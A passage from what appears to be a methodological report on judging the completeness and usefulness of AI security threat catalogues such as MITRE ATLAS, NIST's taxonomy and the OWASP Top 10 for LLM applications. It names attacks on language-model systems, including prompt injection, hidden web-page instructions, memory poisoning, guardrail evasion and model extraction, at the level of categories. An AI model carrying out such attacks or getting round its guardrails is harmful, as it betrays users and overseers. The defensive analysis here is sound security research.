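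Some repetition remains in the published list. One entry includes software that suggests edits and runs tools without telling the user, and a later entry covers only that problem, so a framework that omits the problem loses points twice. Removing duplicate or implausible threats can change a score considerably. A catalogue that covers 120 of 193 threats scores 62%, but if 40 of the 73 missing threats turn out to be duplicates or implausible, it covers 120 of 153, or 78%.

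The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from those documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. The reference set therefore leaves out much of what the older frameworks cover. The low scores of these frameworks are fair evidence that they cover few of the new problems of multi-agent systems, but not that they are incomplete overall.

### Comparison with incidents and code

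Makers of a catalogue can use records of real attacks to confirm that a threat is plausible. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) compared ATLAS with research papers and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found 26 attack scenarios that ATLAS had not documented, 12 in the database and 14 in papers.

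Foundjem and colleagues described the 26 scenarios using ATLAS's own tactics and techniques and suggested adding them as case studies, so ATLAS wasn't missing 26 kinds of attack. In one scenario, an attacker prepares misleading inputs and uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. ATLAS already had a technique for each step but didn't have an example of this attack.

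The result is mildly encouraging for ATLAS. It would be stronger if one person had first described each attack in ordinary words and a second person had then classified it, with the option of answering "none". People who can choose only from one catalogue's labels tend to pick the closest label.

Catalogue makers also have to check that the incidents are relevant. The 12 from the database include the 2016 theft of about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund on a blockchain. The thief exploited a flaw in the fund's code, which had nothing to do with machine learning. In another case, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to carry out a $35 million bank fraud. They used AI as a tool rather than attacking an AI system, so whether the case belongs in a catalogue depends on the catalogue's scope.

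Foundjem and colleagues also searched 854 machine-learning code repositories for reported vulnerabilities, found them in 86, and sorted them into 35 types. Denial of service was the most common, with 951 occurrences, and many of the others were ordinary software flaws such as memory errors and poor input checking. An attacker could exploit these flaws, but their presence doesn't show that anyone has. The repository with the most vulnerabilities was a collection of Python tutorials, so the counts are also a poor guide to risk.

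Even so, the chatbot team could learn from such a search. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, was the most frequent source of vulnerabilities, and none of the six classes would prompt the team to check the libraries it uses. The malicious model file in attack 10 is a related problem, because the company downloaded that too.

If every incident fits, the catalogue may be complete or its classes may just be very broad. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database into nine domains, and all of them fit. Of these, 81 fell under misuse, a domain that includes prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI, which call for very different defences. Another 36 fell under unreliable outputs and seven under supply chain, which left only nine incidents to test the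 other six domains.

The 133 incidents are those that people noticed and reported over less than six months, and Huwyler suspects that companies rarely disclose failures such as bias. If the incidents were a random sample instead, fitting all of them into the taxonomy would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 2.2% of similar incidents fall outside it. Sorting the same incidents into the taxonomy's 53 narrower sub-threats would have been a harder and more useful test.

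### Saturation

Saturation comes from interview research. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed in 1967 that researchers stop gathering data on a topic once new cases add nothing to it. To apply this to a catalogue, its makers ask reviewers, one after another, to list attacks unaided. The makers remove duplicates, count how many new attacks each reviewer adds, and stop when, say, three reviewers in a row add none.

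Suppose the chatbot team consults seven machine-learning researchers, who contribute 8, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 new attacks. The three zeros are weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. If each researcher had a 10% chance of listing a particular missing attack, the chance that the last three would all miss it is 0.9³ ≈ 73%. The team would need 29 zeros in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The attacks that only one person listed are more informative. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new:

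chance of something new ≈ items seen exactly once / total observations

If the seven lists have 50 entries, including five attacks that only one researcher mentioned, then about 5/50 = 10% of the next researcher's entries should be new. The average list has seven entries, so the next one should add about 0.7 new attacks. The team may have been a little lucky to get three lists that added none.

Both calculations apply only to the next reviewer of the same kind. Even when seven machine-learning researchers have nothing left to add, a security practitioner may immediately mention malicious model files. Saturation shows only that a particular group has little more to offer on a given task. Before stopping, makers should ask at least one or two people from another background, and start counting again if they add something.

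The result also depends on how the team defines a new attack. The lists will never saturate if every rewording of a refund scam counts as a separate attack, but they may saturate after two reviewers if only new classes count. The team should decide on the definition before the first reviewer starts, because it will be tempted to merge borderline attacks once it wants to finish.

### Capture-recapture

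Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Makers of a catalogue can treat two reviewers as the two catches. Each reviewer independently lists attacks that the catalogue omits. Suppose reviewer A lists 12 omissions, reviewer B lists 10, and six are on both lists. B found six of A's 12, which suggests that B finds about half of all omissions. Since B found ten, there should be about 20. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ omissions with m in common, the estimated total is:

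N = n₁n₂/m = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different omissions, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. If they had nine in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 120/9 ≈ 13. They would also have found 12 + 10 − 9 = 13, and the catalogue's makers would conclude that none remained.

Shared reading can produce the second result without making the catalogue any more complete. Suppose there really are 20 omissions, and a well-known survey article describes nine of them. Both reviewers have read it and list all nine. Of the other 11 omissions, A thinks of three and B thinks of a different one:

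| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who read the same survey |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that A lists | 12 | 12 |
| Omissions that B lists | 10 | 10 |
| On both lists | 6 | 9 |
| Different omissions found | 16 | 13 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 13 |
| True total | 20 | 20 |
| Omissions still missing | 4 | 7 |

The second pair found fewer omissions, yet their estimate implies that they found them all. Their estimate also looks more precise, because a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 25 for the first pair but only 13 to 15 for the second. The second interval doesn't include the true total of 20.

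The makers could reduce this error by excluding the nine omissions that came from the survey. A and B have no other omissions in common, which gives the makers no reason to think the catalogue is nearly complete.

Reviewers' lists will overlap too much if some omissions are easier to notice than others, even if the reviewers have never read the same paper. Suppose ten of the 20 omissions are obvious, with a 90% chance that each reviewer notices them, and ten are obscure, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer will find about ten, and about 8.2 will be on both lists. The estimate is then 100/8.2 ≈ 12, far below the true total of 20.

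The opposite error happens when reviewers specialise. A machine-learning researcher and a network security engineer might list 12 and 10 omissions with only two in common, which gives an estimate of 60. A mixed panel is better at finding gaps but violates the assumption behind the estimate. Makers who want both a mixed panel and a usable estimate can recruit at least two people from each background and make a separate estimate for each group, though the numbers will be small.

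### The record in software inspection

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. In an inspection, several people read a design or code and note its defects. Capture-recapture estimates how many defects remain, which helps them decide whether to inspect it again. Researchers can test the method on documents whose defects they already know, but they can't test it this way on attacks on machine learning because nobody knows the full set.

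In those tests, the estimates were often too low, as one would expect if inspectors find the same easy defects. An evaluation by Lionel Briand and colleagues in 2000 recommended using at least four inspectors, along with a method called the jackknife that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the jackknife uses the number of items that only one person found. If k reviewers find S different omissions, and f of them appear on only one list, the estimate is:

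N = S + f(k − 1)/k

If four reviewers find 16 omissions, six of which appear on only one list, the estimate is 16 + 6 × 3/4 = 20.5. Shared reading still biases this estimate downward, because some omissions that would have appeared on only one list appear on several.

Inspectors can also more easily tell whether they have found the same defect, because they can point to a line of code. The two coders in *Agents of Chaos* listed 280 and 251 attacks, with 164 in common. Capture-recapture gives a total of (280 × 251)/164 ≈ 429, yet the final list had only 284. When coders divide attacks differently, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows, even if neither coder has missed anything.

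A catalogue's makers can measure how well reviewers notice gaps by deleting some known entries and asking the reviewers what is missing. Software testers call this error seeding. If reviewers notice four of ten deleted entries and also report six real omissions, the makers can estimate that there are 6/0.4 = 15 real omissions in total. The deleted entries are probably easier to notice than the real omissions because someone has already described those attacks, so 15 is more likely to be too low than too high.

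The total number of attacks also changes as people invent new ones, whereas a finished document has a fixed number of defects. Capture-recapture can at best estimate how many attacks reviewers like these could name today.

### Can a finite list be complete?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests. The proof, in an article by Vassilev (2026) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. If guardrails can never be complete, the same may be true of attack catalogues.

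The preprint by Vassilev (2025) considers a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless introduction.
2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Therefore, infinitely many forbidden prompts can only come from programs longer than n.
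3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms that some prompt needs a program longer than n. The program then outputs that prompt.
4. This search program is itself much shorter than n, because writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. If it ever produced a prompt, that prompt would not need a program longer than n after all. So the checker can never confirm such a statement, even though infinitely many of them are true.

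The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how long a program has to be to output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but a filter that searches for the word will block all of them.

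The example shows that the theorem alone doesn't establish the conclusion Vassilev draws from it, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The conclusion may well be true in practice, and the article offers better support for it elsewhere. Real policies forbid harmful meanings, and language is ambiguous, so no filter can always tell whether a question about how people break banks' encryption comes from a historian, a student or a thief.

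A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to write.

The theorem has even less bearing on attack catalogues, which are outside the article's main argument. A guardrail needs a decision for each prompt, whereas a catalogue needs only a class for each attack, and a finite number of classes can cover infinitely many things, as "even" and "odd" cover all whole numbers. Every attack on a model either includes a step before the end of training or doesn't, so a catalogue with those two classes would stay complete whatever attackers invented.

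Those two classes, however, would be too broad to help a defender much, as would the single class called "attacks". Defenders need specific techniques, and a list of techniques can become incomplete whenever someone invents another. Taxonomy makers can get some completeness and some specificity by dividing the top level with yes-or-no questions, so that every attack has a place there, and treating the techniques below as a list current on a certain date. If a new attack fits a top-level class but none of the techniques under it, they can add it to the list under that class.

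NIST's practical advice also applies to catalogues, and it does not depend on the theorem. NIST recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, that developers update their defences against what the teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For a catalogue's makers, this means repeating the checks after each release. An inward comparison takes much less work after the first time, because the makers only have to classify entries added since the last one.

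## Coverage bias in catalogues and in expert opinion

Research papers, incident reports and reviewers' memories all over-represent some kinds of attack. A catalogue or panel that inherits this imbalance has coverage bias. Collecting more material doesn't correct it, because new papers and reports will probably over-represent the same kinds.

### What researchers publish

Academics tend to study attacks that they can run and measure in a laboratory. Evasion attacks on image classifiers suit them because the images and models are free to download and the result is a single number, the share of images the model gets wrong. Attacks on a company's monitoring tools are harder to study because researchers would need access to the company.

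NIST drew on this literature for its 2019 draft taxonomy. In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) responded with *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They argued that the literature concentrates on the properties of algorithms and neglects the many things an attacker might want from a working system.

Their main example is a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a small picture of each one. At a secure door, it helps ensure that nobody enters without a badge and PIN. If a winter hat keeps the model from detecting someone, that person can slip in behind a colleague. The saved pictures help auditors. In a pharmacy, the same model counts customers in a queue. There, the hat causes only a wrong count, but anyone who turns on picture saving violates the customers' privacy. People who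 think only about ways to fool the model would worry about the hat in both places and overlook the pictures.

Galyardt and colleagues also identified specific gaps in NIST's draft. Companies use benchmark data to check that a running model still works. An attacker who corrupts this data can make a good model look bad, which wastes the company's money on retraining, or make a failing model look good. The draft had a category for the first attack but not for the second. It also defined poisoning as an attempt to increase misclassification, which left out models that don't classify, such as one that groups similar documents. Galyardt and colleagues warned that readers could underestimate the risk to such systems because nothing in the definitions would lead them to consider it.

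NIST has since dealt with much of this. Oprea and Vassilev replaced the draft in 2023 with one arranged by the stage of a system's life and the attacker's goals and capabilities. In NIST's announcement of the finished taxonomy, Vassilev said that it considered "all types of AI systems". Everyone who wrote the 2019 draft worked at NIST or MITRE, whereas the 2025 edition also had authors from Northeastern University, Cisco and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It's hard to say how much the comments contributed, since the spread of chatbots would have forced some of these changes anyway. NIST still relies on a literature review, so it can easily miss an attack that nobody has written a paper about.

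### What companies report and sell

A company notices at once when its chatbot goes down, but it may never learn that a competitor has spent months copying its model. Even if it finds out, it may prefer to keep quiet. Incident databases therefore overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice and hard to keep quiet.

Older records of attacks on ordinary computer networks give some idea of how much such records can miss. According to MITRE's *Contribute* page, ATT&CK accepts only behaviour that real attackers have used. Yet Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, which compared 22 public sources of statistics, found that a third of the techniques appeared in none of them during the period it covered. The same was true of 85% of the narrower sub-techniques. Some of these techniques may have been rare at the time, and some sources may have reported only the broader technique.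 But a maker who used the 22 sources as a reference set would still have had no evidence about a large part of the catalogue.

Security vendors have better data than the public, but they record only what their products watch. A company that sells email filters will have millions of malicious emails and nothing about corrupted training data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, collects sightings of ATT&CK techniques from vendors. It warns that such data introduces biases and uses a diverse set of providers to reduce them, which helps to the extent that the providers miss different attacks.

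Vendors also help to write catalogues. MITRE ATLAS added more than a dozen techniques in September 2025, mostly about AI agents, with the help of Zenity, which sells security for agents. The additions may well have been needed, but a vendor has less reason to help document attacks that its products don't address. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the more recent expansion of ATLAS. Five are banks, several sell security products, one is a healthcare company, and none is a school or a charity. Banks therefore had a much easier way to contribute their experience than schools did, though this doesn't prove that ATLAS neglects schools.

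### What experts remember

People tend to overestimate the likelihood of things that come to mind easily, and security experts probably do too. A reviewer will tend to assign a higher likelihood to an attack that was in the news last month, or that they wrote a thesis on, than to one they read about once.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about the attacks that dominate research, including poisoning, evasion and model extraction, and had them name their most pressing security challenges in their own words. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but participants appeared more concerned about ordinary security threats, such as stolen computing resources and poor access control. Those who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often reasoned that it couldn't work in their application.

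The sample probably leaned towards people who take attacks on machine learning seriously. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a software library that tests models against such attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they lacked knowledge or experience of the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. The finding that participants were more concerned about ordinary threats is more convincing because the recruitment would have favoured the opposite result.

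Participants who said they knew more about machine-learning security were also more concerned about individual attacks. The survey doesn't show whether they understood dangers that others missed or whether familiarity made the attacks seem more likely. Either way, anyone who recruits only specialists in adversarial machine learning as reviewers can expect higher ratings for the attacks those specialists study. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack among the real ones, a precaution that others could borrow. If a reviewer rates the invented attack highly relevant, the reviewer's other ratings deserve less trust.

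The survey also supports SEI's complaint about classification. About two thirds of participants worked with the category labels that classifiers use, but nearly half used numerical values and 42% used unlabelled data. Attacks on models other than classifiers were therefore a practical concern for many companies.

In a later survey of 271 practitioners, published in 2024, Grosse and colleagues compared the threat models behind the six most-studied attacks with the way companies use AI. All of the threat models applied to some real systems, but attack researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they could usually get. Practice has also changed since the first survey, which didn't ask about prompt injection, now the top risk in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications.

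### Twenty-nine voters and 6,639 incidents

OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributions to its 2026 list, but the expert ranking behind it comes from a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Ten of the candidates were on the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the project later merged into broader ones.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared this vote with a record of real incidents. Both help lead the OWASP project, but they present the study as their own, not as an official OWASP document. They collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 received a usable label. Of these, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies that reads more like a collection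 of news stories.

Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, assigned each incident to one of the 20 risks. Lambros and Wilson then estimated the models' precision, which is the share of incidents given a label that belong under it. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the numerical indexes that a system uses to look up documents.

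These two figures can correct a count. Suppose the models file 100 incidents under a risk, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 60%. Only 30 of the 100 belong there, and those 30 are 60% of the true total:

true count ≈ labelled × precision / recall = 100 × 0.30 / 0.60 = 50

Precision and recall are uncertain, so Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model. It starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity, called a prior, and narrows the range as data comes in. They drew 16,000 sets of values from the fitted model and ranked the risks under each set. If a risk's rank varies widely between sets, the incidents provide little information about that risk.

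The expert and incident rankings agreed weakly. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance. Sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both rankings, while five risks had very different positions:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | 90% interval for incident rank |
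|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information in what an agent remembers between sessions. Weaponized abuse means using a model to harm others, for example by making deepfakes.

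### Three quarters vote, one quarter data

The OWASP working group combined the two rankings, weighting the vote at 0.75 and the incidents at 0.25. Lambros and Wilson first put both on a common scale, then calculated the weighted average for each of the 16,000 draws. They defend the unequal weights by arguing that the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and that the incident data is too patchy to overturn it.

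A rough version using only the ranks shows how much the weights matter. A lower score means a higher place:

prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

misinformation: 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25

Misinformation would overtake prompt injection only if the vote's weight fell below about 45%. In the full calculation, prompt injection ranked in the top three in 99% of draws. Misinformation ranked in the top five in fewer than 5% of draws, although it ranked second on incidents alone. The list OWASP published in August ranks prompt injection first and misinformation seventh.

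The way the project merged risks also affects the result. If the project merges a narrow risk into a broad one, the broad risk gains the narrow one's incidents and takes the better of the two expert ranks. These rules can raise the broad risk's position but never lower it, so a project can move an entry up the list by widening its definition.

Lambros and Wilson used only the vote to position three risks (data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption), because they couldn't estimate how many of the relevant incidents the corpus would reveal. The corpus also has little on new threats such as memory poisoning and attacks through MCP tools, which have few public incidents, perhaps because few companies had agents to attack until recently. It also omits attacks that victims never noticed or never disclosed.

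### Biased experts, biased records or different questions

The disagreement could mean the experts are biased. Prompt injection was already first on the 2025 list, which most of the voters had presumably read, and it is probably the most famous attack on language models, so familiarity may have influenced their votes. But the 2025 list can't explain why they ranked memory poisoning fourth, since memory poisoning wasn't on it. They may have favoured recent topics, or they may have foreseen that the attack would become important.

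The evidence of problems in the records is firmer. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 incidents under weaponized abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But only 342 incidents in the whole corpus came from AIAAIC, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws, which are unlikely to contain many deepfakes. They also describe 2,394 incidents that fit none of the 20 risks as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools. At least 2,052 of those came from the software databases too, and many are probably reports of ordinary bugs that happen to mention AI.

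Misinformation's second place is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The evidence for it comes largely from the AIAAIC incidents. Lambros and Wilson had no measurement of precision for these incidents, so they assumed an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 risks, they also had no direct measurement of recall on these incidents and assumed it was about 1%. In the simple formula above, those values turn one labelled incident into an estimated 50. If misinformation is one of the 16, its rank may depend more on the assumed recall than on anything in the database.

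Prompt injection may instead be undercounted. An attacker who uses it to steal customer records has caused both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information, but each incident gets only one label. The original classifier put too many incidents under sensitive information disclosure, and some of them could be injections recorded by their effect. It could also be true, as Lambros and Wilson suggest, that few attacks get through because companies defend well against prompt injection.

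Even perfect records might not match the vote, because the practitioners scored importance and the records measure frequency. A risk that causes 100 incidents a year at $1,000 each does less damage than one that causes a single incident costing $1 million, so experts who rank the second higher aren't making a mistake. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, the blend averages two different measures, and it would be better to publish them separately.

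OWASP could find out more by asking voters to estimate each risk's frequency and typical harm separately. If their frequency estimates match the incident records, the original disagreement was mostly about harm. If they still rank prompt injection as the most frequent risk, either the voters or the records are wrong, and examining a few dozen incidents more closely might show which. On current evidence, faults in the records and the difference between importance and frequency are the better explanations for the disagreement, but the interval around kappa is too wide for a firm conclusion.

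### Is the expert ranking "robust"?

Lambros and Wilson describe the expert ranking as robust because "four frontier classifiers and a ground-truth check do not move it". They first fixed a rule for what would count as a better classifier, then had four models relabel the evaluation incidents. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.74 on balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common classes equally, compared with 0.863 for the original classifier. None would have ranked the risks clearly better.

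Comparing results across classifiers tests the incident ranking but not the expert vote, because the 29 practitioners voted without using a classifier. Stable results show that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which model does the labelling, but they don't show that the experts are right. The study's only test of the vote is the comparison with the incidents, which gave a kappa of 0.20.

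The four-model check has weaknesses even as a test of the incident ranking. Three of the four models have the same names as the three that labelled the corpus, and all four date from 2024 or 2025, so they may repeat the original models' errors. Lambros and Wilson also describe the original classifier inconsistently. They say in one place that its models can mark an incident as out of scope, and in another that it forces every incident into one of the 20 risks.

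The ground-truth check compared the classifier's ranking of the risks with one based on 1,200 incidents that a person had labelled. The rank correlation was 0.918, where 1 means identical. But one of the project's authors labelled all 1,200 incidents, and the same labels had also been used to calibrate the classifier. This reviewer chose a label, then saw the models' answers, then made a final decision. The first choice differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or in about 900 incidents, while the final decision differed in only 553. So the reviewer apparently switched to the models' answer in at least 347 cases. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but the labels are not independent of the classifiers they were used to judge.

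The classifier did worse on a second set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, where it reproduced 26% (about 12) of the labels assigned by another OWASP group. Lambros and Wilson call this modest corroboration, which seems to overstate the agreement.

They acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work exploratory, say its main limitation is having a single reviewer, and have published the reviewer's first and final labels so that others can check them. Properly testing the vote would require data on later outcomes. For example, OWASP could compare the 2026 vote with the harm each risk causes in 2027, and see whether the vote predicts that harm better than a ranking based on 2026 incidents alone.

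### Documented and foreseen attacks

If incident records lag behind new threats, catalogue makers may want to include attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks "rather than forward-looking scenarios". They also say ATLAS has gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems that coordinate several agents.

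Cisco sells security products, and the report promotes a rival framework with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Its table compares frameworks on seven dimensions that Cisco chose. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, and no other gets more than one "Yes". ATLAS gets "No" for "Multi-agent/tools", although three months earlier MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools. The "No" was therefore wrong about tools, though the complaint about coordination between agents may still have been fair.

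The main criticism also needs qualifying, because ATLAS accepts techniques without evidence of a real attack. It labels techniques "Feasible" if they have worked in research, "Demonstrated" if they have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if attackers have used them in a real incident. Cisco's description fits ATT&CK better, since MITRE adds hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and red-team methods to that catalogue only with evidence that real adversaries use them.

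Catalogues have good reason to require some documentation of attacks. Someone who has carried out an attack knows which steps it needs and what traces it leaves, so defenders can test for it. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that let companies rehearse prompt injection against their own chatbots, and nobody could write such a script for an attack described only by a sentence in a table. Requiring documentation also keeps a catalogue to a manageable size, since a language model can generate imagined threats much faster than experts can check them. Without the requirement, vendors would have an incentive to add threats that their products stop.

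A catalogue built from documented attacks is biased towards the kinds of attack that get documented. ATT&CK gives priority to common behaviour with clear public references, which favours attacks on companies that publish their incidents. Teams designing systems meant to last ten years also need to consider attacks that don't exist yet.

ATLAS's labels are a sensible compromise, and its website now lets users filter techniques by them. A team deciding which alarms to install this month can start with realized attacks, while designers of a new system can include feasible ones too. The labels reflect the evidence for an attack rather than its danger, so a feasible attack may be more dangerous than a realized one. Purely imagined attacks probably belong in a separate list, along with the evidence each would need to join the main one.

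### Reducing the bias

A mixed panel is the most obvious remedy for coverage bias, though it can't supply knowledge that none of its members has. Averaging everyone's ratings also loses much of the benefit of a mixed panel. If specialists rate model extraction 5 and system owners rate it 2, an average of 3.5 hides their disagreement, which is the most interesting result. Validation reports should give each group's ratings separately, even though the groups will often be too small for precise figures.

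Reviewers who list attacks before seeing the catalogue are less anchored by it, though they will still think of famous attacks first. The catalogue's makers should keep these original lists and publish them beside the final judgements. Outsiders could then estimate how much the catalogue influenced its reviewers, just as the two sets of labels in the OWASP study show the models' influence.

Catalogue makers who check their catalogue against recorded incidents can sample a fixed number from each sector. Suppose they have 1,000 records, with 900 from software companies, 80 from banks and 20 from hospitals. A random sample of 50 would contain one hospital incident on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. Taking 15 from each sector guarantees 15 hospital incidents. The makers would then need to adjust for the uneven selection before estimating how common each attack is, and the sample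 would still include only incidents that hospitals chose to report.

Published exclusions help readers see what a catalogue leaves out, though its makers can disclose only the gaps they know about. Lambros and Wilson name the six new risks that the working group considered but kept out of the top ten, so a team that runs agents knows to look up memory poisoning elsewhere. This is more useful than a general warning that a list is not exhaustive. In 2020, SEI likewise suggested that NIST acknowledge in its taxonomy how little researchers knew about attacks on systems outside supervised learning.

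Dated revisions let users see how old a judgement is and reverse a bad one. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK in October 2026 with a detailed record of changes, and restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11. But a recent date may mean only that someone corrected a spelling mistake. NIST's page for its 2025 taxonomy has helpful dated notes about a corrected file and an error on one page, but it doesn't give the date when anyone last searched for missing attacks. Maintainers could record that date separately, along with the sectors and sources they searched.

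## Testing whether a catalogue helps to build better threat models

Makers of a catalogue usually defend its usefulness with expert opinion, like the ratings in the supply-chain study, or with adoption figures, like OWASP's download count. But experts can like a catalogue that makes no difference to their work, and companies may adopt one because a customer expects it. To test usefulness directly, researchers have to compare threat models built with and without the catalogue, which requires a way to judge their quality.

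### Reviewing a single threat model

Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, repeat four questions that the security specialist Adam Shostack set for threat modellers. They ask what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and "Did we do a good enough job?" An outside reviewer can help with the last question by checking six parts of the finished threat model. For the chatbot, the review might go like this:

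| Part | What the reviewer checks | A fault in the chatbot team's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether it includes everything the system depends on | It leaves out the public repository that supplied the model |
| Assets | Whether it names everything worth protecting | It lists customers' data but not the computing budget |
| Attackers | Who they are and what they can do | It considers people who type into the chat window but not people who publish web pages |
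| Routes | Whether each attack could work, step by step | It has a user deleting customer records through the chatbot, which cannot delete anything |
| Assumptions | What the team takes for granted | It assumes that the old support conversations contain no private data |
| Threats ruled out | Why the team dropped them | It dismisses model extraction because of a daily query limit, but a patient competitor could stay below the limit |

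Finished threat models tend to list only the threats that teams kept. Teams often don't record which threats they rejected, so reviewers can't challenge those decisions.

### Scoring a list of threats

To compare many threat models, researchers need numbers. They usually compare each team's list of threats with a reference list from experts. A true positive (TP) is a correct threat, a false positive (FP) is an incorrect one, and a false negative (FN) is a threat that the team missed:

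precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose experts adopt the ten attacks from the chatbot example as their reference list. A team working from the six-class catalogue submits ten threats, and seven match the list, so precision and recall are both 7/10. The team missed the slow copying of the model, the complaint letters that reveal an address, and the malicious model file.

The graders should look more closely at the team's other three threats before marking them wrong. In one, a user misspells abuse to get it past the company's filter. Another involves an altered photograph, although the chatbot accepts only text. The third rewords the threat of a web page with hidden instructions, which the team had already listed. If the graders accept the misspelled abuse as a real threat, they should add it to the reference list, which raises precision to 8/10 and recall to 8/11, or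 0.73.

The score also depends on how the experts wrote the reference list. If they had gone through the same six classes, they would probably have left out the malicious model file, which fits none of those classes. The team's original recall would then be 7/9, or 0.78, even though the team had found no additional threats.

A simple count gives every attack the same weight. Suppose three of the ten attacks are severe, and the graders give three points for each severe attack and one for each of the others, for a total of 16. A team that misses three minor attacks has a weighted recall of 13/16, or 0.81. A team that misses the three severe ones has 7/16, or 0.44, although both teams found seven attacks.

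### Fifty-seven students and STRIDE

Microsoft's STRIDE is one of the best-known threat-modelling methods. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then check each element against six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each kind, a catalogue of threat trees lists specific attacks to consider.

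Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed all or part of a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two of the researchers graded the teams' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. The table shows the strongest team, a fairly typical one, the weakest, and the average of all ten:

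| Team | Correct | Incorrect | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Typical | 18 | 3 | 44 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Weakest | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Average | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Most of what the students reported was correct, but on average they missed nearly two thirds of the threats. They took about 33 minutes to identify each correct threat, and teams that worked longer did not find more. The results were similar in the third year, when four teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls (precision 0.76, recall 0.31).

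The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. This is a good reason to distrust usefulness ratings. Someone who finds 20 threats with a catalogue and misses 40 will probably feel that it worked, because they don't know about the ones they missed.

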